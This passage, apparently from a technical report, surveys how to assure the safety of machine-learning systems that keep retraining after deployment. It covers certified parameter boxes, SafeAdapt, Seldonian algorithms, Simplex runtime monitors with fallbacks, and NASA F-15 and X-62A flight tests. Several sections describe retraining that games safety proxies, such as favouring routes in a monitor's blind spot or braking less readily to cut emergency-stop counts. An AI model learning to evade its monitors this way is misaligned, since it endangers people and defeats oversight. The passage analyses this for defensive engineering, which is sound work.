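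One of their two systems is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with several sensors. A sensor may slow down or fail during a mission, when nobody can communicate with the vehicle. It responds by changing its speed or by switching sensors on and off, subject to four requirements:

- It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres travelled.
- Its sensors use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
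- Among the configurations that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.
- If it finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change, it stops.

Suppose one sensor takes 5 readings a second, 90% of them are accurate enough, and the vehicle moves at 2 metres per second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in 5 seconds and gets 25 readings, of which 22.5 are good on average. If the sensor's rate then drops to 4 readings a second, the vehicle gets only 18 good readings on average and breaks the first requirement. The vehicle can slow down to 1.5 metres per second, which raises the average to 24 if the accuracy stays the same. At 3 joules a reading, the sensor would then use 80 joules over the 10 metres, well within the limit.

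ENTRUST calculates the probabilities with a model checker, and the result also goes into the assurance case as evidence for the new configuration. The argument about the controller that chooses the configuration does not change, because engineers verified that controller before release.

The other system trades foreign currency and chooses among outside suppliers for services such as market data. Each run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and finish within 5 seconds. If the software can't find a suitable combination of suppliers within 2 seconds of a change, it places no orders. Calinescu and colleagues built proof-of-concept versions of both systems and report that their experiments show ENTRUST can produce adaptive software and its assurance cases in different fields.

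These reconfigurations are planned. Three sensors give eight on-off combinations at each speed, and the designers knew all of them in advance and had a model that predicts what each one will do. The warehouse robot's retraining can produce any of a vast number of components, and no comparable model predicts how a new one will respond to a person who steps out from behind a shelf. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the vehicle itself and its requirements are correct.

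The warehouse could copy one feature of ENTRUST. The ENTRUST vehicle defaults to a safe response when the evidence is missing. A robot on the same principle would stay parked each morning until a person or a system had completed the argument for the new version.

### Turning live data into failure estimates

A dynamic case needs numbers from operation, and a single average can mislead. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide operation into situations, such as a rainy night or a clear day, and keep a separate score for each. They suggest collecting the data in "shadow mode", in which a component runs and engineers record its output but nothing acts on it.

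In each situation, they count successes and failures and start with the equivalent of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *s* successes in *N* observations,

estimated success rate = (*s* + 1) / (*N* + 2), and uncertainty = 2 / (*N* + 2).

With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. If the system could be in more than one situation, it splits the observation between them by probability. When the probability of rain is 80%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

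Herd and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data from eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true values. They then tested a neural network that finds objects in pictures taken from cars. The table shows how well it detected people.

| Situation | People present | People detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
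| All pictures | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

An engineer who saw only the first row would think she knew the detector's success rate almost exactly. But in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector missed 17 of 22 people. That is too few pictures to measure the rate well, but plenty to justify keeping the car off the road until somebody collects more. Herd and colleagues also combine the situations into one overall success rate. It is 65%, the same as the simple average, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large because it accounts for the situations with little data.

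The starting assumption visibly affects the estimate when data are scarce. In fog, a pessimistic assumption gives 22% and an optimistic one 28%, while on clear days the choice makes almost no difference. The only observation of a truck on a foggy night was a miss. From this, the formula gives a success rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is reasonable because the true rate is unknown.

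The detector was fixed, the pictures were recordings, and only the conditions varied. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method never discounts old observations, which is a serious weakness for a system that learns. If the system's performance drifts, thousands of old successes will make the estimate look certain long after it has stopped being accurate. Herd and colleagues plan to add a way to discount old data.

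Forgetting has a price, though. Suppose the warehouse reduces the weight of all earlier deliveries by 10% each night. However long the robot runs, the total weight of its record can never exceed

200 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 2,000 deliveries.

By the 3/*p* rule, a clean record of that size supports a strike rate of about 1 in 667. To support a rate of 1 in 73,000, the record must be equivalent to 219,000 deliveries after discounting, so the warehouse would have to discount old evidence by less than 0.1% a night. Evidence from two years ago would then still count for about half as much as last night's. The warehouse therefore can't show that the robot is safe using a record that keeps up with the changes, because a large enough record would describe software that retraining replaced long ago.

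Dividing the record into situations leaves even less data for each one. Herd and colleagues warn that with dozens of conditions the number of combinations grows very quickly, and most of them will contain hardly any data. Their method also cannot assess a situation that nobody thought to define.

### When the warning comes too late

None of these studies examined a system that was learning in the field. A monitor for such a system would have to detect a bad version within the one day that version is in service.

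A monitor that counts strikes registers nothing until somebody has been hurt. Picardi and colleagues recommend watching for events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops. Suppose the warehouse counts close passes, and a normal version makes about two a day. One night's retraining doubles the rate to four. An alarm that sounds at five close passes in a day will catch the bad version on its first day only 37% of the time, and with a normal version it will give a false alarm about once every nineteen days. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but cause more false alarms. The robot retrains again before a second day's data could confirm whether the version is bad.

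When a version runs for only one day, its data will almost never include the rarest failures, because a situation that arises once a year has only about a 1 in 365 chance of arising that day.

Learning can also make a warning sign unreliable. If the reward penalises emergency stops, retraining will tend to reduce them. It may do so by making the robot drive more carefully or by making it brake less readily for people. In both cases, a monitor that uses the number of emergency stops as a measure of danger will report an improvement. Engineers can study once how the warning sign relates to accidents in a fixed system, but that relationship may change in a system that learns.

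The rule that updates the case also needs validating. People chose its alarm threshold, its rate of forgetting, its list of situations and its links between assumptions and claims, and any of these choices may be wrong. Herd and colleagues tested one such error by filing results from clear days under the wrong situation. Even a few misfiled results had a visible effect in situations with little data. By their formula, filing 22 clear-day results under fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated success rate there from 25% to about 44%.

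A missing link in the argument is harder to find than a wrong number. If the engineers forget to link the claim about aisle 4 to the assumption that the floor is dry, the claim will remain marked as supported even when the monitor reports a spill.

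## Proving that learning stays within limits

Tests and monitors check one version at a time, after training has produced it. Before the first night of learning, the warehouse robot's maker could instead try to prove that every version that nightly retraining can produce will brake for people. One proof could cover all 365 versions produced in a year.

The maker can choose a region of parameter values, prove that every point in it is acceptable, and prevent training from leaving that region. The proof is needed because the maker can't check every possible version individually.

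### A proof about two parameters

Suppose the component that retrains also decides when to brake. It computes a score,

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and the robot brakes when the score is at least 0.5. Here *x*₁ rates how close a person is, from 1 to 2 for anyone near enough to matter, and *x*₂ is the person's position across the aisle, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Training adjusts *w*₁ and *w*₂. The specification is that the score must be at least 0.5 for every *x*₁ in [1, 2] and every *x*₂ in [−1, 1].

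If *w*₁ is positive, the score is lowest when *x*₁ is 1 and the person stands at whichever edge makes the second term negative, so the lowest score is *w*₁ − |*w*₂|. Across the box of all versions with *w*₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and *w*₂ in [−0.4, 0.4], the lowest score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many versions in the box meet the specification.

One night, training produces (0.95, 0.7), perhaps because most people kept to the right that day. For a person at the left edge with *x*₁ = 1, this version scores 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25, so the robot wouldn't brake. The maker's software therefore *clips* the update, moving any parameter outside its range back to the nearest allowed value. The result, (0.95, 0.4), scores 0.55 in the worst case and passes.

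The proof doesn't depend on the day's deliveries, the reward or the training method. Even if corrupt data pushed *w*₂ to 1,000, clipping would return it to 0.4. The edge of the box doesn't move, so small nightly changes can't add up to a large one the way they did for the robot that took a corner 1% faster each night.

### Finding the region in a neural network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a *locally invariant domain*. It is a connected region of parameter space (that is, all in one piece) that contains the model's present parameters and in which every point provably meets a specification. Searching through regions of every shape is infeasible, so they mostly use boxes, which give each parameter a lower and an upper limit. They find a box in four steps:

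1. **Start from a good model.** The present parameters must already meet the specification, because the box has to contain them.
2. **Bound the outputs.** For each test example, a program works through the network layer by layer and computes limits on what any version in the box could output. These limits may be wider than necessary but never too narrow. This technique, called *interval bound propagation*, costs at most four times as much as running the network normally.
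3. **Enlarge the box.** The program widens the limits to make the box as large as possible. If the worst case breaks the specification, a penalty grows until the box shrinks again.
4. **Certify the result.** The search uses a smoothed version of accuracy, because it needs a quantity that changes gradually. A final check uses the real accuracy.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-parameter example, the box is centred on (1, 0) and has an area of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The largest safe box with the same centre has *w*₁ in [0.75, 1.25] and *w*₂ in [−0.25, 0.25], an area of 0.25. But the smaller box leaves more room to change *w*₂ if new data require it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. The boxes that allowed the most learning appeared early in the search, and later growth seemed to be mostly in parameters with little effect on the output.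 They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose one based on the new task.

Once the engineers have a box, they can use any training method and any data, as long as they clip the result to the box. If the model has to keep several old skills, they compute a box for each skill and clip the result to the overlap.

The guarantee covers the model's *average* accuracy on the old task, and the engineers can only measure that on a sample. By a standard inequality that the paper uses, 1,000 examples call for a safety margin of

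√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

for 95% confidence. If every version in the box gets at least 94% of the examples right, its true accuracy is at least about 90%. The examples must come from the same conditions as the old task, and the engineers must not have used them to choose the box.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a related technique, *abstract gradient training*, which predicts where training can go instead of restricting it. It computes a box containing every parameter value that training could have reached if up to *k* of its data records had been different. If that box lay inside a certified one, the maker wouldn't need to clip. This would help if a few of yesterday's 200 deliveries had faulty labels. It would help much less with tomorrow's training, because all 200 deliveries will be new.

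### Old skills in image and text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their boxes with several ways of stopping a model from forgetting. One of these, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task but doesn't forbid them. Another, InterContiNet, also uses boxes.

In the main benchmark, a small network learns to recognize handwritten digits over five tasks, each covering two digits. All the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well when the network was told which pair a digit belonged to. Without that information, accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The new boxes stayed competitive with the other methods in these harder settings and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. InterContiNet's boxes tended to shrink until they left hardly any room to learn.

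The guarantee did not take long to compute. Learning two of the digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

The researchers also tested classifiers that sorted photographs, detected hate speech and judged the sentiment of texts in several languages. The text classifiers worked from numerical summaries made by larger language models. In all these tests, the researchers kept the large pretrained network fixed and certified only the classifier on top. The classifiers sometimes learned the new task slightly less well than an unrestricted one might have, but they kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the old task.

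### SafeAdapt

A robot needs more than good average accuracy, since one wrong action can hurt someone. Each update also changes the situations the robot meets, so an earlier sample may not represent them. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) adapts the boxes to reinforcement learning by covering every dangerous situation instead of a sample.

The method requires a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A program uses the rule to list every situation with at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there. This list is the set of *safe demonstrations*. The method then finds a box of parameter values around the current policy, within which every version of the policy picks a safe action in every listed situation. As the policy learns a new task, the method clips its parameters to the box after each training step,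 so even the intermediate versions are safe on the old task without a separate monitor to override them.

To find the box, the program needs a condition that it can improve gradually. The policy gives each action a probability, and in use the agent takes the most probable one. If a situation has *M* safe actions, Anisimov and colleagues require their combined probability to exceed *M*/(*M* + 1). With three safe actions and one unsafe one, that threshold is 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so the agent takes a safe action.

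This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose only one of five actions is safe, and the policy gives it 25% and each of the others 18.75%. The agent would take the safe action, but the policy fails the test because 25% is below the required 50%.

The experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the holes are in different places in the old and new tasks. The table compares SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with EWC after each had learned the new task.

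| Lake | Method | Dangerous squares on the old lake where the agent acts safely | Old-lake runs without an unsafe step | Old goal reached | New goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
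| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

The paper gives these as averages over ten runs, but 88% fits seven successes in eight runs and can't come from ten. Either way, the number of runs is small. The 4 × 4 rows come from the standard lake, while the 8 × 8 lake has a different pattern of holes.

In the other world, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every old situation safe and did as well as unrestricted retraining on the new task. But the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, because the method preserves safety on that task but not skill.

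SafeAdapt's guarantee also doesn't cover the *new* holes. If a warehouse moved its shelving and a robot adapted this way, the guarantee would cover only the shelves' old positions. The robot's owners would have to mark the unsafe actions in the new layout and certify a new box.

### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Another approach puts the safety requirement into the learning algorithm and accepts that it will sometimes fail. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, ask the user for a measure of bad behaviour, *g*, and an acceptable failure probability, *δ*. If *a*(*D*) is the model that algorithm *a* produces from data *D*, the designer must ensure that

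Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, use statistical tests to decide whether the data give enough evidence that a new model is acceptable.

Thomas and colleagues first predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% probability.

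They then adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It could improve the treatment with three to six months of data, and it kept the original treatment when it lacked evidence for a change.

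For the warehouse, this would quantify the premise that a new version is *no worse* than the old one, which Littlewood and colleagues had never seen anyone do. But with *δ* = 5%, the guarantee allows a worse version on about 18 nights a year. With only 200 deliveries a day, an algorithm that measured collisions would also keep the old version almost every night. The maker could measure close passes instead, if they remain a good guide to collisions.

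| | Box around a classifier | SafeAdapt | Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assures | Average accuracy on the old task stays above a minimum | The agent takes no action marked unsafe in the old task | A chosen measure of harm stays within a limit on average |
| How firmly | With a stated confidence, because it relies on a sample | With certainty, if its assumptions hold | With a stated probability each time it learns |
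| What people must supply | Representative examples of the old task | A rule that marks every unsafe action | A measure of harm and representative data |
| What bad training data can do | Make the new skill worse | Make the new skill worse | Undermine the guarantee |

### From the box to the warehouse floor

A proof that the robot stays within its specified limits shows that people are safe only if the specification is the right one. Average accuracy would be a poor specification for detecting people. In the pictures that Herd and colleagues used, only 22 of 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so a retrained detector could go from finding all 22 to finding none and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy.

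SafeAdapt's specification is stronger, but it covers only one step. A loaded robot moving at full speed a metre from a person may have no safe action left. The method requires a safe action in every listed situation, so an engineer would have to mark the earlier decision to drive that fast as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest extending the method to specifications that cover several steps, but have not yet done so.

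A specification can also be too easy to meet. A version with *w*₁ = 100 and *w*₂ = 0 satisfies the braking rule, but it might brake for people at the far end of the building and never finish a delivery.

The proof also covers only the inputs included in it. Suppose a worker steps out of a gap in the shelving, so that *x*₂ is −1.5. When *x*₁ is 1, the clipped version (0.95, 0.4) then scores 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, and the robot doesn't brake, although the proof contains no error. A grid of 16 squares is easy to cover completely, but if an engineer divided the warehouse floor into 1,000 squares, one robot and three people could be arranged in up to 1,000⁴ (a trillion) ways, even without considering speeds and loads.

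Larger networks make the proof harder. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies hardware faults that alter a network's stored parameters, which raise the same mathematical question as learning. If only the inputs vary, the parameters are known constants and each layer's calculation stays simple, but if the parameters vary too, unknown parameters multiply unknown outputs from the previous layer. For a common type of network, this moves the problem into the class ∀ℝ, which is at least as hard as the class for varying inputs and probably harder.

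The problem remains hard even when the box is very small or only one input is checked. Wurm's result concerns the worst case and networks that use some parameters in more than one place, so particular networks may still be easy to check. But it helps explain why practical methods use bounds that are sometimes too cautious.

Those bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up almost unable to change. The maker could accept this and let only the last layer learn, as in the group's larger experiments, but the proof would then cover a robot that learns much less.

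The most practical doubt is whether a box leaves room to learn anything useful. In one digit experiment, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four digits it had seen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised this to 73% by using a small sample of the second task to identify which parameters that task would need. They froze 82.5% of the parameters and gave the rest more room. Without that sample, the best average was 39%, and results varied widely between runs.

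A hospital that plans to add a known disease to its diagnostic model could supply such a sample, but the warehouse often couldn't, because a main reason for learning in the field is that nobody knows what future data will contain.

The maker can regain some room for learning by computing a new box around the current version. In the two-parameter example, no box that contains the starting point (1, 0) can let *w*₂ exceed 0.5. But if the robot has moved to (1.1, 0.4), the maker can certify a new box with *w*₁ in [1.1, 1.5] and *w*₂ in [−0.6, 0.6], since 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Learning can then go further in steps, and every step still meets the original specification. For a real network, the maker must keep examples of the old task to do this, and those examples may become outdated.

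Even with these limits, the method supports a premise about versions that don't exist yet, which the argument from fifteen clean days failed to do. Retraining changes neither the clipping code nor the proof, so an engineer can check both once and rely on them every morning.

She has verified changing software against a fixed specification. She can prove that every version the robot will ever learn scores at least 0.5. She still has to argue that braking at 0.5 leaves enough distance to stop, and that closeness and position are the right things to measure. If the warehouse starts using heavier pallets, the robot will take longer to stop, but the proof will still be correct.

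## Monitoring the system and taking over when it errs

A certified box limits what the robot can learn. The maker could instead let the speed-and-route component learn anything and check each command before it reaches the motors. Checking a command is often easier than predicting every command a retrained component might give, because the check only has to cover the robot's present situation.

The learned component acts as the *primary controller* and proposes actions. A separate *runtime monitor*, simple enough to verify, checks each one. If an action is unsafe, a verified *fallback controller* takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

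Engineers call this arrangement *Simplex*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let them try new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the ordinary way. In reinforcement learning, a related device called a *shield* blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions.

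### One control cycle

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards someone standing in the aisle. Its brakes slow it by 1.0 m/s every second, and up to 0.3 seconds pass before they engage, including the wait for the monitor's next check. The robot travels up to 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m during the delay and 1.5² / (2 × 1.0) = 1.125 m while braking. It therefore needs up to 1.575 m to stop, so its sensors must detect people from further away than that.

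A single cycle might go like this:

1. The sensors report a person 2.0 m ahead.
2. The learned component proposes speeding up to 1.8 m/s, perhaps because people in its training data usually stepped aside.
3. The monitor calculates the stopping distance at 1.8 m/s, which is 0.54 + 1.62 = 2.16 m.
4. Since 2.16 m is more than 2.0 m, the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes. The robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s, so it stops at least 0.4 m short of the person.

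If the learned component had proposed staying at 1.5 m/s, the monitor would have approved it and checked again a fraction of a second later. The monitor has to test the proposed speed as well as the current one, because braking might no longer be enough once the robot reached 1.8 m/s.

### Four premises

The safety argument has four premises:

1. The monitor can observe the dangerous condition.
2. It switches to the fallback early enough.
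3. The fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.
4. Learning cannot alter the monitor or the fallback.

Suppose the fallback could stop the robot safely now. The monitor approves a proposal only if the fallback could still stop the robot safely afterwards, and otherwise the fallback takes over at once. Either way the robot is safe after this cycle, and the same reasoning applies to the next. How the learned component chose its proposal doesn't matter, so if all four premises hold, the safety claim does not depend on what the robot has learned.

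The engineer no longer has to argue that tonight's version resembles last month's, but she has to support each premise, and none is easy to support.

A monitor can't protect someone the sensors miss. If the detector is itself a trained neural network, the engineer needs separate evidence that it finds people more than 1.575 m away. The network that Herd and colleagues tested missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk. Adding a second network may not help much, since learned components tend to share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns. It favours combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The warehouse could add a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object, and have the robot stop for anything in its path without recognising it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also calls for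 a learned component to report "unknown" in conditions it wasn't built for. The monitor could then treat an unknown area as occupied.

Evidence about a frozen detector can accumulate from night to night, even when the driving software changes, as long as new versions don't expose the detector to worse conditions.

However, the robot's sensors can't see through shelving. If a corner hides people until they are 1 m away, the robot can approach the corner at no more than about 1.1 m/s, even if the people stand still. The monitor would need a map of such corners, and somebody would have to update it whenever the shelves move.

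If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 2.7 m in the 1.8 seconds the robot takes to stop from the same speed, so the required detection distance rises from 1.575 m to 4.275 m. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key design challenge in Simplex. Its method computes every position that a vehicle and its neighbours could reach within a short time, and switches to the fallback if these regions overlap. This works if the assumed top speeds are right. Someone who runs may exceed them, but if the monitor assumes that everyone might sprint, the robot will hardly move near people. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) points out that better observation cannot completely remove this kind of uncertainty.

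Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A robot that brakes hard in a turn may drop its pallet on somebody, and on a wet floor that halves the braking force, it needs 2.7 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. The engineer can deal with both problems by restricting the states in which the fallback may have to act, limiting the speed in turns and using the worst permitted floor and load in the monitor's calculation.

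An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a safe fallback is harder to find. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one such check, in which a program simulates the fallback's path from the current state, and the path must stay within limits and end somewhere safe. The engineer then relies on a prediction from the current state instead of a proof about all states, so the model used for the prediction has to be accurate.

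The maker can prevent learning from changing the monitor and the fallback by putting them on a separate computer that the training software cannot write to. But learning can still change how often the robot needs the fallback. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses and the robot needs it once a day, it will fail about once in 27 years. If a new version drives carelessly and needs it 100 times a day, the same fallback will fail about once in 100 days. The warehouse can count interventions and park the robot when they exceed a daily limit. The safety claim is fully independent of learning only if its premises always hold.

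### An F-15 that learned in flight

In early 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural networks kept learning in the air. The networks were designed to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*). Three networks added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. The software could adjust the networks' parameters 80 times a second but could not change the underlying conventional control laws. The designers also capped the parameters and set *dead zones*, ranges of small errors from which the networks would not learn.

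The networks ran on a single computer with no backup. The monitors ran on the aircraft's flight control computers, which had four redundant channels. When a monitor tripped, the aircraft went back to its conventional control laws. The engineers' main fear was a *hardover*, in which a faulty network would suddenly command a control surface to move as far as it could.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe a simulated hardover in which the first monitor disengaged the network at its limit of 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not trip.

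The engineers therefore added a *floating limiter*, which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Commands can change at any rate within a window that slowly follows them. If a command keeps pushing against the edge of the window, the limiter slows its change, stops the network from learning, and disengages the network a fraction of a second later. With this limiter, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

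The team had less success in monitoring the loads on the airframe. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that their model of these loads needed more memory than the flight computer had. They later judged that it would have been too inaccurate anyway. So they flew only manoeuvres in which they expected the worst load to stay within 70% of the design limit. Most measured loads did, but a few on the ailerons reached 84%.

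To imitate damage, the engineers locked the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces. They locked it within 4 degrees of its normal position, because at larger angles a sudden return to the conventional controls could have jolted the aircraft too much. Like the speed limit for a robot in a turn, this limit kept the aircraft out of states in which switching to the fallback might have been unsafe.

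Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold position, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked at its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Locked 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
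| Locked 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Both 7s reflect a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep each other going. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it to a parameter through which the pitch network responded to roll commands. That response reduced an unwanted effect of the locked tail but made the aircraft roll strangely. They used a model to show that a larger value of one parameter in the roll network would have corrected the problem. But the roll network didn't learn from the roll errors because they stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep it from learning too much.

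Pilot A flew this task with the same software and locked tail but had no such oscillation. The networks had learned different parameters with each pilot, so one pilot's good experience was weak evidence of how the aircraft would behave for the other.

Learning did help with some failures. When the engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch by altering its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, pilot A found that learning removed the tendency to oscillate in formation flight. The floating limiter never tripped in normal flying, although it disengaged the networks a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. But the designers built the limiter to catch runaway commands, so it can miss a network that makes the aircraft unpleasant to fly without issuing one.

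### New agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is closer to the warehouse robot because its engineers change the learned software between flights. They trained the AI agents largely in simulation. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, or update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that by September 2023 the dogfighting programme had completed 21 test flights and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

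The system of "safety trips" stayed the same. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits, that engineers proved it in the late 1990s, and that the aircraft's 2022 upgrade left it unchanged. An official involved in the December tests called its design key to testing new agents so quickly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural network controller, treats such trips as a second layer of protection behind the controller's own monitor. A safety pilot on board provides a third layer.

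The agents did not fly exactly as they had in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that pilots found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety. Limits on an aircraft's own flying may not capture how it should approach another aircraft, so pilots still had to judge the agent's behaviour.

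*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports later test flights, from 9 to 20 September 2024, that added a filter to smoothly blend the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The commands came from a human pilot rather than a learned agent. Under the four-premise argument, the source of the commands shouldn't matter, but a person may not find the same weaknesses as a program trained on millions of simulated manoeuvres.

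In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 trainer. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. A parallel programme installed another supplier's agent and tested stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. A safety engineer would most want to know how often these rules intervened, but the Air Force's announcement, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not give that number.

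These programmes show that engineers can replace learned software quickly behind fixed protection, but not how often the protection fails. Even if all 21 flights of the dogfighting programme had been perfect, the 3/*p* rule would exclude only a failure rate above about one flight in seven. The aircraft also had a human safety pilot who could take control, and the warehouse robot does not.

### A robot that keeps stopping

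A monitor that stopped the robot every few metres might keep everyone safe, but the robot would fail validation because it would not do its job.

False alarms could easily have this effect. Suppose the monitor makes ten checks a second during a ten-hour day, or 360,000 checks, and one check in 1,000 wrongly reports an obstacle. The robot will stop 360 times a day, nearly twice per delivery. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses three hours a day.

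The maker could require two alarms in a row before the robot brakes. If the errors were independent, false stops would fall to about one every three days. But they probably aren't, since a shiny floor that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The second check also takes another 0.1 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.15 m, so the maker would have to increase the required detection distance by that much.

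The robot also has to start again after a stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control forever once it has taken over. Their design can return control to the learned controller, and it retrains that controller while the system runs to propose fewer unsafe actions. Their examples include a rover in an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

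The warehouse could similarly penalise interventions in the nightly training, and the robot would probably learn to keep its distance from people. But if the scanner has a blind spot at ankle height, passing close to someone kneeling by a shelf triggers no intervention and so no penalty. Retraining could then favour routes on which the monitor detects less. Fewer interventions would be as unreliable a sign of safety as fewer emergency stops, so the engineer should use an independent sensor to look for blind spots.

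Testing whether a warehouse robot is useful takes much less time than testing whether it is safe. If a new version completes only half its deliveries, the dispatcher will know within hours, but confirming that its collision rate is acceptable would take years. If the monitor and fallback are sound, the warehouse can judge each version's usefulness in a day and base its safety claim on those two parts, which don't change overnight.

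The dispatcher may want to make the robot stop less often by shortening the distance at which it brakes. That would change the monitor, so the safety claim would need new evidence even if the robot had learned nothing that night.

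## Approving changes before they are made

The dispatcher who wants the robot to brake later needs permission, and in principle so does anyone who puts each night's new version into service. It is not obvious who should give it. The maker knows the software best but earns money by keeping the robot at work. The warehouse manager has to answer for a collision but can't tell much from a list of parameters. A regulator is independent of both, but it could not review 365 versions a year of every product that learns.

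A regulator could instead approve the process for making changes, and let the maker release any version that passes tests the two have agreed on in advance. Or it could license the robot as it licenses a driver, for certain tasks in certain places, and re-examine it from time to time.

### Change control plans for medical devices

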